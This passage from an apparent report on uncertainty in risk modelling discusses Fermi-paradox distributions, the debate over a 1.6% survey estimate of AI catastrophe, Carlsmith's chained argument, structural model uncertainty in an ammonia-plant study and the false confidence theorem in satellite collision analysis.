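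They start with an invented case in which nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilisation. Multiplying nine midpoints of 0.1 gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average. The chance of an empty galaxy is then $e^{-100}$, or $3.7\times10^{-44}$. But if the nine factors are independent and uniformly distributed over that range, Monte Carlo sampling gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

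"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" builds distributions for the Drake equation in two ways. The first method draws each of the seven factors at random from other researchers' published values, multiplies the draws, and repeats this many times. The second uses the paper's own distributions for the factors, including a distribution for the rate at which life begins that has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

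| Calculation | Mean $N$ | Median $N$ | Chance of an empty galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, single values | 100 | 100 | $3.7\times10^{-44}$ |
| Invented case, uniform distributions | 100 | 9 | 21% |
| Published values, redrawn | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Their own distributions | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

For the last two rows, Sandberg and colleagues use the chance that $N$ is below 1, which is very close to the chance of an empty galaxy. A few combinations with enormous values of $N$ produce the high means, while many other combinations imply that we are alone. These calculations treat the factors as uncorrelated. Sandberg and colleagues checked two kinds of correlation and found only a modest effect.

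### The 1.6% estimate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, applies the redrawing method to Carlsmith's chain. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The questions differed somewhat from Carlsmith's. They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already been invented, set no deadline of 2070, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

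For each of 5,000 simulated "worlds", the program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions separately, then multiplied the six answers. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, a level that the Future Fund had said would greatly change its priorities. In the results, 33% of worlds were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%, although the essay's text gives the share below 1% as about 38%. The headline figure was a geometric mean of 1.6%.

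The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product. The essay applies it to the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and converts the result back into a probability.

The essay explains that the result is low because high draws cannot make up for low ones. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even if the sixth and last draw is 100%, the highest possible, the product is still 1.3%. The essay concludes from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people who worry about AI have been overestimating the risk.

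### What spread does to the mean and the median

The mechanism does lower the median, as in the Analytica model, but not the mean. Suppose each of six factors is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, for a mean of 0.6. The table compares these with six factors known to be exactly 0.6.

| | All exactly 0.6 | 0.3 or 0.9, independently | All 0.3 or all 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the product | 4.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
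| Median | 4.7% | 2.0% | Between 0.07% and 53% |
| Geometric mean of the product | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance the product is below 1% | 0 | 34% | 50% |
| Chance it is above 35% | 0 | 1.6% | 50% |

If the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so spreading the factors out leaves the mean at $0.6^6 = 4.7\%$. More than a third of the combinations now fall below 1%, but rare combinations with many high factors balance them. If the factors are high or low together, the covariance terms from the earlier section raise the mean to 27%, while the geometric mean stays at 2%.

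These results depend on keeping each factor's mean fixed, whereas the expert in the five-factor chain fixed the medians. An analyst therefore needs to know whether an expert's number is a mean or a median. When Carlsmith gives a premise 40%, he is stating his confidence that it is true. If he were torn between 10% and 70%, with equal weight on each, his probability would still be 40%. His numbers are already means, so further uncertainty about them is no reason to lower the 5%.

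### Why aliens and catastrophes differ

The Fermi calculation needs the whole distribution because the chance of an empty galaxy is not proportional to the number of civilisations. Averaging over the uncertainty gives

$$P(\text{empty galaxy}) = E\left[e^{-N}\right], \qquad P(\text{catastrophe}) = E[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the product of the six premises. Knowing that $N$ has a mean of 100 tells us little about the average of $e^{-N}$. But $Y$ is itself a probability, and its mean is the probability of the catastrophe.

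*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander that illustrates the point with aliens. God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none. One critic of the essay responded with a coin that sets the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%. Before anyone sees how the coin landed, the risk is 18%, so the average is the right summary.

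### The geometric mean as a betting probability

Critics also tested the 1.6% by asking whether anyone should bet on it. In one example, a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, which the player considers equally likely. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which would imply an average loss of $11.

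The case for the geometric mean is stronger when it is used to combine several people's forecasts of one event. A defender cited two large comparisons in which it beat both the plain average and the median, but recommended the plain average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The simulated worlds fit that description, because at most one of them can be ours. The essay's author replied that the distribution was more important than any single figure.

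The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, so the author changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. When a reader asked about outliers, he removed the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of answers to each question, and the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Mixing different people's answers

Drawing each premise's probability from a different respondent also produces combinations that nobody believes. SaferAI's cyber models avoid this by drawing all of an expert's estimates together. A critic imagined two people, one who gives each of the six premises 10% and one who gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks a person separately for each premise, the mean is $0.545^6$, or 2.6%.

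The essay describes this as the strongest argument against the method. It responds that the respondents' answers were only weakly correlated, but it also calculates the result of keeping each person's answers together. Along with the survey's other results, this calculation brings the number of figures from the same 42 people to six.

| How the answers were combined | Probability of catastrophe |
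|---|---|
| Ask for the overall probability directly, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds for each premise, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the plain mean | 17.3% |
| Mix people's answers, then take the plain mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
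| Mix people's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the plain mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Weak correlations are enough to do this, because six premises form 15 pairs, and a 4% increase from each pair would compound to 80%. Switching from the plain to the geometric mean has a much larger effect, cutting the mixed result by a factor of six.

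Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which the essay presents as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, comes from applying the geometric mean of the odds at different stages. Respondents gave most premises high probabilities, and for high probabilities this mean tends to exceed the plain mean. For answers of 50% and 99%, for example, it is 91%, compared with a plain mean of 74.5%. Using it before multiplying therefore raises the starting figure, while using it after multiplying lowers the final figure. With plain means, the result is 9.7% whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication, apart from small differences due to missing answers.

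### Do long chains push estimates down?

Some critics distrust the chain itself because they suspect that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate could suffer from it and describes three ways the estimate might go wrong.

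One problem with chained estimates is that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In the example where six factors are all 0.3 or all 0.9, a forecaster who raised each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, as in the section on dependence, would get the correct 27%. A forecaster who answered 60% six times would get 4.7%, less than a fifth of that.

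People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose each premise has a 99% chance of being true, but a forecaster never assigns more than 90%.

| Number of steps | Correct product | Forecaster's product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 6 | 94% | 53% |
| 12 | 89% | 28% |

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, which makes the product a lower bound. This is probably a smaller problem for Carlsmith's numbers. If the third premise is true, the remaining steps give a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were a tenth of that when the third premise is false, the total would rise from 5.1% to 5.9%.

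The reply to the critics is that short arguments can leave out necessary conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an advanced AI system will take control, but has considered only whether it would be able to. There must also be someone who deploys the system (80% likely), and attempts to correct it must fail (60% likely). Multiplying all three probabilities gives 24%, so leaving out two conditions roughly doubled the estimate.

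Carlsmith checked his figures by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, slightly lower than the 5.1% from six premises, whereas the fallacy would make the six-premise estimate lower. In the short version, he put the step from hard-to-control systems to catastrophe at 20%, while the corresponding premises in the long version multiply to 25%. This is weak evidence because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent.

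The survey gives some support to the critics. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* finds its respondents fairly consistent because their direct estimate of 23.2% is close to the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the average answers to its six questions. But multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the same kind of average gives 2.3%, a tenth of the direct estimate. A few very low products could explain much of this gap. Respondents' direct answers may also have included routes to catastrophe that the six questions excluded. Still, many respondents probably did not believe what their own answers implied, and the survey cannot show whether the chain or the direct answer was wrong.

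### Reading the range

The spread of the simulated worlds comes from disagreement between respondents, and the third of worlds with a risk below 1% show what happens when the program combines the more optimistic answers. The survey does not capture a respondent's own uncertainty about how hard it is to make AI safe. For example, two respondents could both put the risk at 50%, one because they think pure chance will decide the outcome, and the other because they think making AI safe is either easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and that research could reveal which. The survey would record the same number for both.

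The essay defends the distribution with the example of a house that has a 50% yearly risk of fire if a careless electrician wired it and a 1% risk otherwise. An owner who knew only the average risk might buy expensive insurance, when it would be better to check who did the wiring. This is a good reason to look beyond the mean if the high and low values correspond to something a person could discover. An analyst who wanted such a distribution for AI would have to ask respondents what facts would change their estimates, and by how much.

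The answers to individual questions better show where people disagree. Respondents as a whole gave a 57% chance that an AI system capable of great damage would go on to disempower humanity, while the self-described experts gave 76%. The essay attributes almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals to this question. But on a logarithmic scale, which suits totals calculated by multiplying probabilities, it accounts for about 62%, and the question about deliberate misuse accounts for another 22%. The best starting point for narrowing the gap is therefore the question of whether people could still contain such a system.

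For a decision that depends on the probability of catastrophe, the best figure from these answers is probably 17.3%, because it is the plain mean of estimates chained separately for each person. It is still only the average opinion of 42 volunteers from communities that were already interested in the danger.

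## Uncertainty about the structure of the model

Monte Carlo sampling, intervals and p-boxes all evaluate the same model $M$ at different inputs, so the calculations so far cover only the possibilities written into $M$. Even if the expert's median of 0.2 is exactly right for every factor in the five-factor chain, the attack could still work differently from the model.

| How the attack really works | Probability of success |
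|---|---|
| Five steps, as in the model | 0.00032 |
| A sixth step, also with probability 0.2 | 0.000064 |
| Four steps, because attackers can skip step three | 0.0016 |
| Five steps, with ten independent tries at step three | 0.0014 |
| Ten independent routes, each like the first | 0.0032 |

In the last three rows, the risk is above the regulator's limit of 0.001, and no amount of research on the five factors would reveal this. Even bounds that look certain depend on the model's structure. In the earlier interval example, the product was guaranteed to be below 0.000998, but that guarantee would not hold if there were even one route around the safeguard.

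### One route or many

If attackers have ten independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.00032)^{10}=0.0032.$$

The output range changes too. With independent lognormal factors on every route, the 90% range is 0.000068 to 0.0015 for one route and roughly 0.003 to 0.009 for ten. An analyst who had thought of only one route would therefore report a 90% range that lies entirely below the likely risk.

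Dependence works differently for routes than for steps. If the routes have probabilities $a_1,\dots,a_n$, then

$$\max(a_1,\dots,a_n)\;\le\;P(\text{at least one succeeds})\;\le\;\min(1,\;a_1+\dots+a_n).$$

If ten routes each have a 0.00032 probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is between 0.00032 and 0.0032, depending on how their outcomes are related. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the highest possible risk when any one of several rare events is enough, but it can badly understate the risk of a chain in which every step must succeed. If no two routes can succeed together, four are enough to exceed the regulator's limit.

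People who publish AI risk models seldom claim to cover every route to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps one pathway for each of six risks and warns that other plausible scenarios may exist. Touzet and colleagues find that public scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. SaferAI's nine cyberattack models do not account for kinds of attack outside those nine.

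*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this process is meant to move events out of the unimagined group. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Jackson and colleagues describe another search method, which traces paths both backwards from each kind of harm and forwards from what an AI system can do. Both methods should find some missing routes to harm, but neither can show that none remain, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge of their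 own method.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for errors that nobody has found. A risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster, $X$, only on the condition that its argument is sound. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, $\neg A$ that it isn't, and $q$ is the chance that it isn't, then

$$P(X)=(1-q)\,P(X\mid A)+q\,P(X\mid\neg A).$$

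Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The formula gives

$$10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a better calculation that brought the first term down to one in a trillion would hardly matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. A physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that it would cause a black hole disaster. Nobody's argument is reliable enough for a figure that small to be the actual risk.

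The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly.

They separate three places where an argument can fail:

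- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **The model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.
- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.

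Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier accelerator in New York State, began operating, physicists calculated that the risk of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

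That argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless. This shows how hard it is to choose $P(X\mid\neg A)$. Retraction rates are some evidence of how often arguments fail, but very little evidence of how great the danger is when they do. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they found no argument that it was.

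A flaw in the argument could also mean that the risk is lower than calculated, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument shrinks the correction, in answer to the objection that the correction never ends because every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But if a tenth of the first argument's flaws are also in the second, the risk is still about 1 in 10 million. The LHC's safety analysis used three arguments with different physical assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to AI safety cases, where combining alternative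 arguments can reduce the number of assumptions that the conclusion needs.

The correction matters much less for estimates that are already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Suppose Carlsmith's argument, which gives 5.1%, has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is anywhere from 0 to 20%. The corrected estimate is then between 4.6% and 6.6%, so it could be lower or higher than the original.

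### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Analysts can learn how much a model's structure matters by giving several teams the same problem. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on the European ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams had the same documents and visited the site. Six estimated probabilities.

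| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in a 10-inch pipe per year, first round | 0.00000002 | 0.0004 | 20,000 |
| The same, after the teams agreed on shared assumptions | 0.0000008 | 0.0000046 | 6 |
| Failures of a truck unloading arm per year, with shared assumptions | 0.00000015 | 0.0021 | 14,000 |
| Distance at which gas from a burst pressurised tank would kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
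| The same, for a ruptured ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m | 154 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe arose because the teams interpreted the question differently. Some analysed 10 metres of pipe and others 900, and some accounted for the pipe being in use only part of the year. Once they all used the same length and hours of use, their results nearly agreed.

The unloading arm is a better example of structural uncertainty. One team added three causes of failure that the others had not modelled in this way: the truck moving off during unloading, a defective flange, and a badly connected flange. No general failure data existed for these, so the team guessed their frequencies, and the guesses dominated its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. Leaving out a cause sets its frequency to zero, which is surely too low, but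 the team's guesses may have been far too high.

Shared assumptions did not always narrow the spread. For a ruptured truck tank, it grew from about 150-fold to about 3,100-fold because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between rounds. Four of the eleven scenarios still had spreads of more than 100-fold by Lauridsen and colleagues' own figures, although they say that the revised frequencies mostly differed by one to two orders of magnitude, with the unloading arm as the exception.

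The teams also meant different things by the "catastrophic rupture" of a refrigerated tank. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once, others assumed that a concrete wall held most of it, and one assumed that part of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the scenario's definition as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk. These choices would affect real decisions. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, although the project invented a dense population to make differences visible.

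The six teams that used probabilities agreed more closely on rankings than on numbers. All six ranked the truck tank rupture last. The seventh team counted how many independent failures an accident required, without considering how probable each failure was, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely accidents. Agreement on a ranking may therefore depend on using the same method.

Teams seem unaware of how much their results differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier reliability exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of results between teams. In another exercise in that series, *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed dependent failures in the same system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

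The spread between teams' results still doesn't measure their error, because they could all be wrong in the same direction. Checking for that requires observations. *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion* describes an exercise, run between 2021 and 2024, in which 21 teams modelled ammonia releases and compared their results with gas concentrations from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody can run a comparable trial for most AI catastrophes, but teams could at least model the same scenario independently.

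### Four ways to respond

An analyst who doubts the model's structure can build rival models and show their results side by side. If the five-factor chain gives 0.00032 and a rival model with several routes gives 0.05, a reader can see that the routes matter more than anything in the chain. But the regulator still has to decide, and may ask for one number.

Averaging provides one. The analyst gives each model a weight, $w_k$, for the probability that it is the right one, and calculates

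$$P(X)=\sum_k w_k\,P(X\mid M_k).$$

With a weight of 0.9 on the chain and 0.1 on the rival, the result is

$$0.9\times0.00032+0.1\times0.05=0.0053.$$

About 95% of this comes from the rival model, despite its small weight. If the analyst had chosen a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the answer would have been 0.0028, and with 0.01 it would have been 0.0008, below the limit. The expert's five careful ranges hardly affect the answer compared with this one guess. The formula of Ord and colleagues has the same weakness, since it averages a calculation with an alternative that nobody has modelled.

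Data can improve on the guessed weight. If 100 comparable attacks had all failed, that outcome would have had a probability of 97% under the chain and only 0.6% under the rival. Applying Bayes' theorem would cut the rival's weight from 10% to about 0.07%, and the average would fall to 0.00035. Without such a record, the analyst can report the weight at which the decision changes, which here is about 1.4%. A regulator who thinks the rival has at least a 1 in 50 chance of being right should treat the attack as over the limit.

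Sometimes the weights on the models don't affect the decision. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) finds that averaging is worth less when one structure is almost certainly right, and that its value also depends on how sensitive the losses are to the choice of action. If a safeguard is cheap enough to be worthwhile under both models, the decision to adopt it doesn't depend on the 1.4% figure.

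A third response keeps one model and adds a discrepancy term, an uncertain quantity that represents the gap between the model and the world. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) distinguishes internal from external discrepancy. Analysts can measure internal discrepancy by experimenting on the model, for instance by adding random noise to its intermediate states. They have to judge external discrepancy from what they know of the model's limitations. The paper suggests that adding even a flat 10% of extra error is much better than adding none.

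Ten per cent may suit a physical simulator, but it would be invisible in the five-factor chain. On a logarithmic scale the chain becomes

$$\ln Y=\ln x_1+\dots+\ln x_5+\delta.$$

The ASSURANCE spreads suggest a much wider range for $\delta$. If $\delta$ has a median of zero and a 90% range of a factor of ten either way, the results change as follows.

| | No discrepancy | Factor of ten either way |
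|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |
| Mean | 0.00050 | 0.0013 |
| 90% range | 0.000068 to 0.0015 | 0.00002 to 0.0051 |
| Chance above 0.001 | 11% | 25% |

The mean is now over the limit. But centring the term on zero treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely, when missing routes can only cause underestimates. An analyst who suspects missing routes should shift the centre upwards, though the size of the shift is another guess.

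Finally, instead of choosing weights, the analyst can report bounds over all the models, here 0.00032 to 0.05. These bounds cover only the models on the list. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) assumes that every model on such a list is wrong to some degree. Its decision rule also allows for probabilities that none of the models gives, with a penalty that increases with their distance from the set of models. The analyst must still choose the size of that penalty, so the rule doesn't remove judgement either.

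### A race instead of a chain

The structure of Carlsmith's model has received much less attention than its numbers. A companion essay to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, tested one structural assumption. Carlsmith's model does not represent time, so it estimates the probability that AI systems get past every obstacle to a catastrophe without accounting for the possibility that something else happens first.

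The essay replaced the chain with a model of which of three outcomes comes first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a solution to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) that removes the danger. The program drew dates for each from a survey of people interested in AI risk and recorded which came first. The essay fixed the other probabilities at their means to isolate the effect of structure, and the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

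The uncertainty about dates explains why. In the survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median for alignment was 2060. If the model uses only the medians, alignment always arrives too late. But if the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070, and the two dates are independent, alignment comes first in three of the nine combinations. That would reduce 9.8% to 6.5%.

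The essay makes a good case that a model's structure can matter as much as its numbers, but 6.7% is not obviously a better estimate. Adding other events that could happen first can only lower the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, so the new figure was certain to be lower. Part of the reduction comes from nuclear war and other disasters happening first, which would also be terrible outcomes. Respondents may also have allowed for alignment arriving in time when they estimated the chance of catastrophe, in which case the model counts it twice. The essay concedes that alignment may not be a single event with a date, and that Carlsmith's simpler model does not need to assume it is.

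### One chain or many routes to an AI catastrophe

Nate Soares raised a more basic objection in a review of Carlsmith's report. Modeling catastrophe as a chain assumes that every step must go wrong for it to happen. One could equally treat catastrophe as the default and list the things that must all go right to prevent it. Forecasters call the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive.

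The choice of structure can determine the result. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about any of six steps and gives each a probability of 50%. If catastrophe requires all six to go wrong, its probability is $0.5^6=1.6\%$. If avoiding catastrophe requires all six to go right, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. A critic of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* thought that many survey respondents answer close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident. He predicted that a similar survey with Soares's structure would give far higher estimates, which he thought would be just as biased.

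He suggested building several models, asking people how good each one is, and averaging the results. The essay's author replied that Carlsmith's was the only model he had found with enough detail to use, and that more routes don't necessarily raise the risk in question. For example, if AI is easy to misuse, a deliberate catastrophe might come before an accidental one. Another commenter suspected that disjunctive models are rare because the routes overlap, which makes them hard to combine.

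Conditional probabilities can deal with the overlap, much as they do in a chain. The analyst asks for the probability of the first route, then of the second given that the first didn't lead to catastrophe, and so on. Three unrelated routes at 5% each give

$$1-0.95^3=14.3\%.$$

But if all three routes depend on whether alignment is hard, a forecaster who learns that the first route didn't lead to catastrophe has some evidence that alignment is easy. The forecaster might then give the second route 2% and the third 1%, for a total of 7.8%.

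## Judging whether an output range is honest, misleading or uninformative

In the five-factor chain, the chance that the attack exceeds the regulator's limit is 11% if the factors are lognormal and independent, 29% if they are perfectly dependent, and anywhere from 0 to 100% if the analyst uses only the expert's percentiles and assumes nothing about dependence. All three calculations are correct, so the regulator needs other grounds for choosing between them.

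### Three tests

Three questions apply to any output range:

- Does it contain the truth as often as it claims to?
- Does it follow from what somebody knows?
- Does it settle the question that the decision-maker asked?

An honest range contains the true value as often as stated and is based only on what somebody knows. A misleading range fails one of these conditions, usually because it is too narrow. An uninformative range may be honest, but it does not help with the decision.

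Coverage is hard to check because it requires a record of outcomes. RAMAS's *Why it's necessary*, a page from the makers of Ferson's Risk Calc software, reports that NASA put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 10,000 per flight, while the observed rate was about 1 in 70. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in 11,000. Coverage is also not enough by itself. An analyst who reports a probability range of 0 to 1 nine times out of ten, and an obviously wrong range the tenth time, has 90% coverage but provides no useful information.

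An analyst can check whether a range follows from what is known by asking who would defend each assumption. Most of the common faults that RAMAS lists, such as unjustified independence, are covered earlier. Another fault is treating people's choices as chance. Suppose attackers can use a method that works 1% of the time or one that works 20% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know which they will use might give each a probability of one half, for an average success rate of 10.5%. But competent attackers will pick the better method, so the factor should be 20%.

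An attempt to be cautious can also put an unsupported number in a model. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online post, describes an analysis of the origins of COVID-19 that used a guess of 10% for how often researchers would alter a virus in one particular way. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the guess and everything multiplied by it would be wrong by a factor of 100, even though "at least 10%" can sound modest.

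A range's usefulness for a decision depends on the threshold as much as on the width. If a regulator's limit is 0.001, a range of 0.002 to 0.5 is enough to show that the risk exceeds it, but a range of 0.0009 to 0.0011 is not, because it includes values on both sides of the limit.

### How worse tracking makes satellites look safer

A range can fail the coverage test even when the analyst has good data and calculates correctly. In the best-known case, satellite operators estimate how close a satellite will pass to another object and compute the probability of a collision. They typically move the satellite if this probability is 1 in 10,000 or more (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*).

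Suppose the objects collide if their centres pass within $R$ of each other, and the estimated position has a standard error of $\sigma$ in each direction. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of a collision is

$$P=1-e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The table uses an $R$ of 10 metres. Its last column comes from a formula for the share of real direct hits that would reach the threshold, given in Morris, Hejduk and Newman, *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*.

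| Position error | Collision probability if the estimate is a direct hit | Collision probability if the estimate is a 200 m miss | Real direct hits that trigger a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.020 | 0.000007 | 99.5% |
| 100 m | 0.0050 | 0.00068 | 98% |
| 500 m | 0.0002 | 0.00018 | 50% |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 |

With an error of 1,000 metres, no measurement can trigger a manoeuvre, because even the most alarming one gives a collision probability of only 0.00005. An operator could therefore get a reassuring figure by tracking the satellite badly. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) discusses this effect, known as probability dilution. Once the error is ten times $R$, the calculation gives at least 99.5% confidence that the satellite is safe, whatever the data.

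Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows only that both cars are there can say they are probably not side by side, but only because the car park is large.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that dilution is a special case of something more general. Take any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution $Q$ for an unknown quantity $\theta$. Choose any confidence level $1-\alpha$ and any frequency $p$, both below 1. Then there is a claim $A$ that is false, but for which

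$$\Pr\big(Q(A)\ge 1-\alpha\big)\ge p,$$

where the outer probability is over the data that the analyst might have collected. The method will be at least that confident in a false claim at least that often.

The proof uses little more than a very small interval around the true value. A smooth distribution assigns almost no probability to such an interval, so it assigns almost all its probability to the false claim that the value lies outside it. If the first factor of the five-factor chain is really 0.2, the expert's lognormal distribution assigns more than 99.9% probability to the claim that the factor is not between 0.1999 and 0.2001.

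The theorem becomes a serious concern if the claims it affects include any that people act on. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) concedes that the mere existence of affected claims may not be a serious concern. A commenter on the online post illustrates why the theorem can look harmless, comparing it to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole and noting that, before the shot, anyone would have bet heavily against the bullet landing there.

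*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) finds that the claims vulnerable to false confidence are, roughly, those that place a quantity outside a convex region (one without dents or holes). "The satellites will miss each other" is such a claim, since it places one satellite outside a disc around the other. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) rejects the objection that false confidence affects only trivial claims, and gives an example from ordinary regression.

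Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the more extreme cases of false confidence involve non-linear functions of several unknowns, such as the product of step probabilities in a chained model. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about any step of an attack and gives each step's probability of success an independent uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The computed probability that the attack's chance of success is below the regulator's limit of 0.001 is 18% with five steps, 84% with ten and 99.996% with twenty. If each of the twenty steps really succeeds 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 12% of the time, so the analyst is almost certain that the attack is below the limit when it is far above it. This example uses no data, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than the theorem.

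### What Bayesians and others reply

Bayesians defend the low probability on the grounds that satellites rarely collide. Suppose passing objects are spread evenly over a square 2 kilometres wide, with a satellite at its centre. About 1 in 13,000 will come within 10 metres of the satellite. If an operator with no tracking data gives every encounter that probability, the probability will match the long-run frequency of such close passes. The operator will be wrong about every satellite on a collision course, but nobody can identify those without data.

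The disagreement is therefore about which average matters. The theorem averages over possible data with the truth held fixed, while the Bayesian also averages over possible truths. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

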